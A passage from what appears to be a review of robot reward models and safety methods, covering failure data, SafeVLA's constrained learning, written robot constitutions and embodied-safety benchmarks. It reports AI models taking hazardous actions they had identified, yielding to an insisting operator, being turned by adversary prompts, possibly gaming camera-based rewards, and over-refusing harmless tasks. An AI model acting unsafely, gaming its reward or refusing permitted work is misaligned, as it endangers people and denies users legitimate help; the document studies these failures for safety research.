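Tian and colleagues blame the training data. Robot datasets mostly contain successful demonstrations because developers collect them for imitation, and mistakes are of little use for that. Real failures are also slow to collect and can damage equipment. The researchers therefore ask companies and laboratories to keep and publish the failures that already happen during testing and normal use.

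One experiment tested whether examples of failure improve GVL, a method that prompts a general VLM (here GPT-5) to score progress. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos of failures improved accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks. Adding a score for each moment of those videos improved it by about 10 per cent, even on pouring and tool use. However, the examples covered the same tasks as the test, so the gains don't show that the model would recognise bad behaviour in a new task.

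### Training on failures

Training on failures has also improved real robots. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) adapted Robometer with at most ten recordings per task, most of them failures. They compared four sources of recordings: an operator guiding the arm by hand, the robot's own policy, a person doing the task with bare hands, and a simulator. They then used each version of Robometer to train π0 on three real tasks.

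Training with the original Robometer gave an average success rate of 40 per cent, compared with 60 to 73 per cent for the adapted versions. The largest problem was cup stacking, where some cups were already stacked at the start and the original model estimated that the task was about half done before the robot had moved. Training with it lowered success on this task from 45 to 5 per cent, even though a person also labelled whether each attempt succeeded.

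Failures recorded by guiding the robot's arm gave the best average, but videos of human hands and simulated robots, which are easier to collect, came fairly close. Each average comes from 60 trials, so the full range, from 60 to 73 per cent, is a difference of eight successes. The experiment also adapted Robometer to the tasks it would judge, so it is stronger evidence for collecting failures when the task is known than for a general solution.

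Training Robometer on more failures did not always help. Ten recordings per task from the robot's policy improved its scores on a separate test, but 20 lowered them below those of the unadapted model. Overfitting is a possible cause, because training also lasted longer with more data.

Reward models with better test scores did not reliably produce more successful robots either. Across 15 combinations of reward and task, the correlation between ranking accuracy and the robot's success was only 0.40, and could be due to chance. RoboReward had found a much stronger relationship, 0.83, in simulation. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues point out that a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress faithfully, and that an accurate estimate of progress may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot.

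Developers can also record mistakes in the middle of successful attempts. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) released 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles, with labels for the exact frames in which something goes wrong. The training score falls during a mistake and rises again during the recovery. Robometer and other models learn about falling progress from reversed videos, which contain no real recovery.

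The REMORA model tracked progress more accurately than SARM, an earlier model that used reversed video. REMORA also has a memory of past frames and chooses its score differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the error labels. Every recording in the dataset ends in success, and the labelled mistakes cover only 1.3 per cent of the frames. A model can therefore learn a lot from the dataset about recovering from a drop, but nothing about attempts that end in failure.

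### Cameras, explicit checks and abstention

Extra cameras help if the model is designed to combine them. On videos from three cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for lost progress rose from 0.348 with one camera to 0.514 with all three. Five robot reward models with separate inputs for different cameras also improved, and they did better with a poor main view plus two others than with a good view alone. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views as tiles in one image, did not improve.

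Part of the gain for four of the five robot models may come from an unfair baseline, because the single-camera test filled all their inputs with the same picture. Switching the main camera also changed the models' judgments more often than running the same input again did. More cameras cannot correct a model that gives credit for the wrong basket even when the basket is clearly visible. Tian and colleagues make a similar point about touch and force sensors, noting that people judged the RoboArena attempts well without them.

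Another approach is to check each requirement explicitly, including the right object, the right destination and the absence of collisions. So far the evidence favours narrow checks. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise whether the middle drawer was open. In a second drawer setup, Robometer alone raised success by 8.4 points but also raised wrong-drawer failures by 3.8 points. Multiplying its score by the classifier's score raised success by 15.5 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. But the classifier alone did just as well, so adding Robometer had no measurable benefit. The classifier needed 384 labelled attempts at this one task, and general reward models are meant to avoid that kind of work.

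General models that write out the steps before scoring have not yet shown the same benefit. Listing the steps helps only if the model also judges correctly whether the robot has completed them. ProcVLM lists the remaining actions and then estimates progress. On RRM-Bench-1K, its progress estimate fell in 34 per cent of the moments when the task was advancing, and its final scores filtered attempts no better than chance.

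Abstention is the least tested remedy. Liang and colleagues mention ProgressLM, a model that can answer "unanswerable" when the video does not match a reference demonstration, but not when the camera misses the result. A confidence estimate might serve the same purpose, though Tian and colleagues argue that developers cannot calibrate one against false successes without failures in the data.

Training would also need a rule for attempts that the reward model leaves unscored. When a document model is trained on illegible pages, a badly chosen reward can favour refusing to read over an honest attempt. Similarly, a robot can affect what the camera sees, so if an unclear view received a higher reward than a visible failure, the policy could learn to finish with the robot's arm in front of the lens. Sending unclear attempts to another camera or a person would remove that incentive, provided that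 the robot gets no reward until one of them has confirmed the result.

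## Safety constraints and written rules for robots

A robot that brings a mug to the table typically gets the same task reward whether it steers round a vase or knocks it over. If the route through the vase is quicker, training may favour it. Learned reward models don't reliably correct this, since some score a collision as progress.

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how rewarding only task success affects the safety of household robots in simulation. A policy trained only to imitate demonstrations found and picked up the right object in 14.0 per cent of attempts and caused about 14 unsafe events per attempt, mostly collisions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only success raised the success rate to 60.5 per cent and unsafe events to 43 per attempt. On two easier tasks, unsafe events fell, so a task reward can discourage accidents that interfere with the task,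 but it gives the robot no reason to avoid other accidents.

An instruction can also sound harmless but be dangerous to carry out. If a robot holding bleach is told to "pour this into the waste beaker" and the beaker contains acid, obeying produces chlorine gas.

### A limit on unsafe events

SafeVLA uses constrained learning. The policy maximises its expected task reward $J_r$ while its expected safety cost $J_c$ stays at or below a limit $b$:

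$$\max_\theta\;J_r(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\theta)\le b$$

GRAPE's collision costs and SmoothVLA's smoothness reward also encourage gentler behaviour, but neither sets a limit. In SafeVLA, a program adds 1 to the cost for each of five kinds of unsafe event:

- **Corners:** the robot collides with something in a confined space.
- **Blind spots:** it hits an object that it saw earlier but can no longer see.
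- **Fragile collections:** it disturbs other objects in a cluster while handling one of them.
- **Critical points:** it makes an unstable object fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table. The program finds unstable objects by giving each one a tiny push.
- **Dangerous equipment:** it touches something on a list of hazardous items.

To enforce the limit, Zhang and colleagues turn the problem into a contest between the policy and a multiplier $\lambda$, which sets the price of an unsafe event:

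$$\min_\theta\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\big[-J_r(\theta)+\lambda\,(J_c(\theta)-b)\big]$$

After each round of attempts, the multiplier changes by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_c-b)\big)$$

The cost weight $\lambda$ rises while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and falls when it is below the limit. The policy is trained with PPO, using one value model for reward and another for cost. Apart from PPO's cap on the size of updates, the advantage of an action is $(A^r-\lambda A^c)/(1+\lambda)$, where $A^r$ is its reward advantage and $A^c$ is its cost advantage.

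The table uses SafeVLA's settings for finding an object: a starting multiplier of 0.001, a step size $\alpha$ of 0.035 and a limit of about 2.3 events per attempt. The event counts are invented. The last column is for a shortcut that brings 0.5 more reward than expected but causes one more collision.

| Measured cost | Multiplier afterwards | Advantage of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.001 | +0.50 |
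| 11.6 | 0.33 | +0.13 |
| 8.0 | 0.53 | −0.02 |
| 4.0 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| 1.9 | 0.57 | −0.05 |

After two updates, training begins to discourage the shortcut. A developer using a fixed penalty would have to guess the right size for it in advance.

### Fewer collisions, more success

The team trained the robot in AI2-THOR, a household simulator, with 150,000 generated houses, and tested it in houses it had not seen. The starting policy, SPOC, chooses among 20 commands, such as moving the base 20 centimetres, so PPO can use its action probabilities directly. FLaRe is the same policy after reinforcement learning with only a task reward. The limit on unsafe events was 20 per cent of FLaRe's count. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of unsafe events per attempt.

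| Training | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SPOC) | 43.0%, 13.5 | 86.0%, 10.3 | 14.0%, 14.0 |
| Task reward (FLaRe) | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
| Task reward with safety penalties | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

SafeVLA's costs, summed over the three tasks, were 83.58 per cent lower than FLaRe's, which is the paper's headline result. Its success rate also rose on every task, so it did not reduce costs by standing still. On tasks that no policy could complete, SafeVLA caused 2.2 unsafe events per attempt, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe.

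The policy's results depended on the training houses as well as the multiplier. When the team trained in simple one-room scenes without the five hazards, the policy caused 5.0 events per attempt to find an object, and its success rate fell to 64.5 per cent.

### Does the count measure harm?

SafeVLA assigns a cost of 1 to both a knife falling off a table and a bump against a door frame. Corners and blind spots make up 96 per cent of FLaRe's cost in the paper's breakdown, so SafeVLA mostly learned not to bump into things. Contact with dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 events per attempt with FLaRe to 0.065 with SafeVLA. These events are rare and the difference may be chance, but the method allows such an increase because the published training loss adds all five costs together and applies one multiplier to the total. A policy can therefore meet the limit by avoiding frequent bumps while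 a rarer and worse kind of event increases.

Zhang and colleagues reply that the method also accepts costs weighted by severity, and that they chose equal costs because severity depends on the setting. The general form of their problem also allows separate limits for the worst events, which would be another remedy. Someone would still have to decide how much worse a burn is than a broken glass.

The researchers also tested SafeVLA and FLaRe on five new categories of unsafe behaviour proposed by GPT-4, including falling objects and collisions with walls. SafeVLA caused 0.5 such events per attempt and FLaRe caused 11.1. But the original five categories already covered at least 95 per cent of the events in each new one, so this is weak evidence that the SafeVLA policy learned a general idea of safety. The evidence from real robots is also limited, because the researchers published videos of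 a two-armed robot doing a picking-up task but did not report a collision rate.

Another objection is that the limit applies to the average attempt. SafeVLA's policy for finding and picking up objects still caused eight unsafe events per attempt. *VLSA* (2025) argues that such training makes safety a soft goal, with nothing to enforce it once the robot is running. It proposes a separate constraint layer that works without further training. *ShieldVLA* (2026) instead changes the training: it estimates which situations the robot can still keep safe, pursues reward only within them, and trains the policy to recover near their edge. Across five benchmarks, the paper reports 57 per cent less safety cost on average than SafeVLA and a success rate 13 percentage points higher. *SafeDojo* (2026) predicts the costs with a video model, which could avoid some of the accidents involved in trial and error.

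### Writing rules from photographs

A simulator's contact sensors can't detect hazards that depend on meaning, such as giving peanuts to someone with an allergy. For these hazards, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used constitutions, which are lists of rules in plain language, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). Chatbot developers use such lists to produce training feedback, but Sermanet and colleagues put the list in the model's prompt and left the model unchanged.

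They generated most of the rules automatically:

1. The software takes an ordinary photograph of a home or office, recorded by a robot or by a person with a head camera.
2. Google's VLM Gemini 1.5 Pro proposes a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot or a chainsaw on the table.
3. An image generator makes the change.
4. Gemini invents several contexts for the new picture, writes good and bad instructions for each, and writes rules that would prevent the bad ones.

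Context matters because a demolition robot may have a good reason to pick up a chainsaw, while a robot butler does not. One resulting rule is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

The second source is a collection of injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. Gemini turned cases from 2023 into short situations, such as a man slicing carrots who considers leaving the guard off the slicer. Sermanet and colleagues describe the reports as a source of both rules and test questions, but the generated robot constitutions they tested came only from the photographs.

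To combine thousands of rules into one list, a program goes through them and adds each rule only if the list doesn't already cover it and adding it creates no ethical conflict. A language model then revises each rule by repeatedly inventing a situation in which following the rule would be wrong and writing an amendment to handle that situation. Asimov's first law of robotics, for example, says that a robot may not injure a human being, which would forbid surgery. The amended version tells the robot to minimise harm.

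### How well the rules match people's judgments

ASIMOV, the benchmark the team built from the same material, tests whether a model can judge if an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. When the prompt includes a constitution, the model instead judges whether the instruction violates it. The alignment rate is the share of answers that match human labels. The validation set has 1,140 of these labels.

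The team also ran an adversary test, in which they prompted the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution. This shows how much the written rules contribute when the model's judgment is unreliable.

| Constitution given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Characters | Normal prompt | Adversary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
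| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Short "good person" rule, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| 32 generated rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's best alignment rate, 84.3 per cent, is the average of the two results in the last row. In normal use, the constitution that achieved this rate scored only about four points higher than no constitution, and a rule 1/300 as long did slightly better. The constitution's advantage appears when the model has been turned against its own values. The four-point gain is uncertain because the team picked the best of 339 constitutions using the same questions that measured the gain, and asked a vaguer question when the model had no constitution.

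Amending improved the generated rules but made Asimov's laws worse. Long constitutions slow a robot down because the model has to process the text with every request.

A constitution can also be used to check outputs, with a second model judging whether each command from the first breaks the rules. On seven driving situations in which an attacker had already tricked the main model, the checking model caught all seven dangerous commands with several of the constitutions. It also caught all seven with no constitution, once its prompt asked for reasoning and warned it about tricks. Having a second model may therefore matter more than the rules it is given. Sermanet and colleagues only sketched a full robot system with such a checker. In a live video demonstration, their checker forbade cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items.

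### Training models to follow the rules

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark to video and to the limits of a robot's body. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in written situations 92.3 per cent of the time on average. From video, GPT-5's accuracy was 40 percentage points lower and Claude's was 27 points lower. In another test, the prompt gives a limit, such as a maximum weight, and the model points to the objects in a picture that the robot may handle. The tested models broke the limit in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases.

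Here the team did use rules in training. They fine-tuned a Gemini robotics model on 200 pictures with worked reasoning that listed each object and marked whether it met the limit. They then used PPO to penalise any answer that pointed at a forbidden object. The trained model broke the limits less often than any other model tested, and its reasoning was half as long as before. A separate test found no significant change in pointing accuracy, which suggests the model wasn't avoiding violations by pointing at nothing. The training teaches the model to apply whatever limits the prompt contains, so an operator can change them without retraining.

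Google DeepMind released its latest robotics models in July 2026. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the planning model follows safety instructions and detects nearby people better than its predecessor and other leading models. It stops a humanoid robot when a person approaches and lets it resume once the area is clear. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that tests whether the planner refuses unsafe commands to its tools, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when unsure.

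Google DeepMind's own conditions of use are more cautious. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses such as healthcare and transport. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes robots' stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### Contact and meaning

SafeVLA's costs and DeepMind's rules cover largely different dangers:

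| Event | SafeVLA's cost | A written rule |
|---|---|---|
| The robot scrapes a door frame | Counts it | Can say "avoid obstacles" but not how to turn |
| A bump sends a knife off the table | Counts it | Helps only if the model foresees the bump |
| The robot serves peanuts to someone with an allergy | Misses it | Can forbid it, if the model knows of the allergy |
| The robot pours bleach into acid | Misses it | Can forbid it, if the model identifies both liquids |

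A safe robot needs both safety constraints and written rules, and a developer can combine them. ShieldVLA partly does this by having a vision-language model (VLM) score the safety of each scene against written criteria, then training on those scores. The scores take the meaning of a scene into account, but they also include the VLM's mistakes.

### Robots that recognise a hazard and act anyway

A model can recognise that an action is dangerous and still take it. In SafeAgentBench, an early test with 450 hazardous household tasks, GPT-4 controlled nine simulated agents. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that the most cautious agent rejected only 10 per cent of the detailed hazardous tasks. AGENTSAFE, a 2025 benchmark, has 8,100 hazardous instructions, and even models that perceived the scene well rejected almost none of them, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis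 of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026).

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) directly compares talking and acting. Each of its eleven tasks pairs a harmless instruction with a hazard in the scene, such as bleach and acid. Each task appears in six forms, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm, and every form includes the information that reveals the hazard. If the model declines, a scripted operator insists up to three times.

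Across six recent models, the share of unsafe outcomes rose from 14 per cent in chat to 47 per cent on a simulated robot arm. Three models with downloadable weights accounted for the whole increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2 to 80 per cent, while the two GPT-6 models never exceeded 10 per cent. A good score on written questions such as ASIMOV's is therefore a poor predictor of how some models will act.

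The models had flagged the danger beforehand in 73 per cent of unsafe cases overall and in 55 per cent of those where they controlled the robot step by step. In one case, DeepSeek reasoned that a mixture would release chlorine gas, poured it anyway and mentioned the gas in its report. Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original instruction in only 2 of 220 step-by-step attempts but gave way to the operator in 54 more. Across all models, most reversals followed a reassurance that contained no new facts.

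SayDo has only eleven tasks, and wording affected the results on some of them. In one, the "mug" is a picture on a monitor, and a text log that placed it "on the screen" misled most models. Still, the unsafe rate was higher with the simulated arm than in chat on all eleven tasks.

The results also suggest a way to enforce written rules. If a model can name the hazard, a separate monitor could use that judgment to block the command, as Alt proposes. The monitor would not help in the 32 per cent of unsafe step-by-step cases where the model never mentioned the hazard. Policies that output movements directly may have a similar gap between knowledge and action. *Act on What You See* finds that VLAs internally distinguish people from objects and register coming collisions, but imitation training does not turn this information into safe movement.

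### When refusing is the wrong answer

The GPT-6 models' caution made them less useful. When they controlled the robot step by step, they left 20 and 28 per cent of SayDo's harmless tasks unfinished, compared with 9 to 12 per cent for the other models. The simulator caused some of these failures, but the models often stopped to ask how to dispose of a harmless liquid. When a hazardous task had a safe solution, such as putting the knife on a clear stretch of worktop, they declined the task 84 per cent of the time. Claude completed 53 per cent of these tasks safely and acted unsafely in 3 per cent, so a model can mostly avoid unsafe actions without declining as often as the GPT-6 models did.

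Refusal can also cause harm. In one of ASIMOV's questions, a school custodian has just mopped the hallway, and the dangerous choice is to leave without putting up warning signs. Newer benchmarks therefore test more than refusal. *GuardianBench* (2026) pairs each scene with safe and unsafe instructions, so a model that flags danger whenever it sees a knife gets the safe instruction wrong. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes six possible responses, among them asking for clarification, carrying out the task within limits and calling a person.

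A vision-language-action (VLA) model that outputs only movements cannot explain a refusal. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) counts it as refusing if the gripper touches nothing and stays within 3 centimetres of its starting point. A robot that failed to start would also pass this test, and only the benchmark's harmless scenes, where the robot has to finish the task, would distinguish that failure from a refusal.
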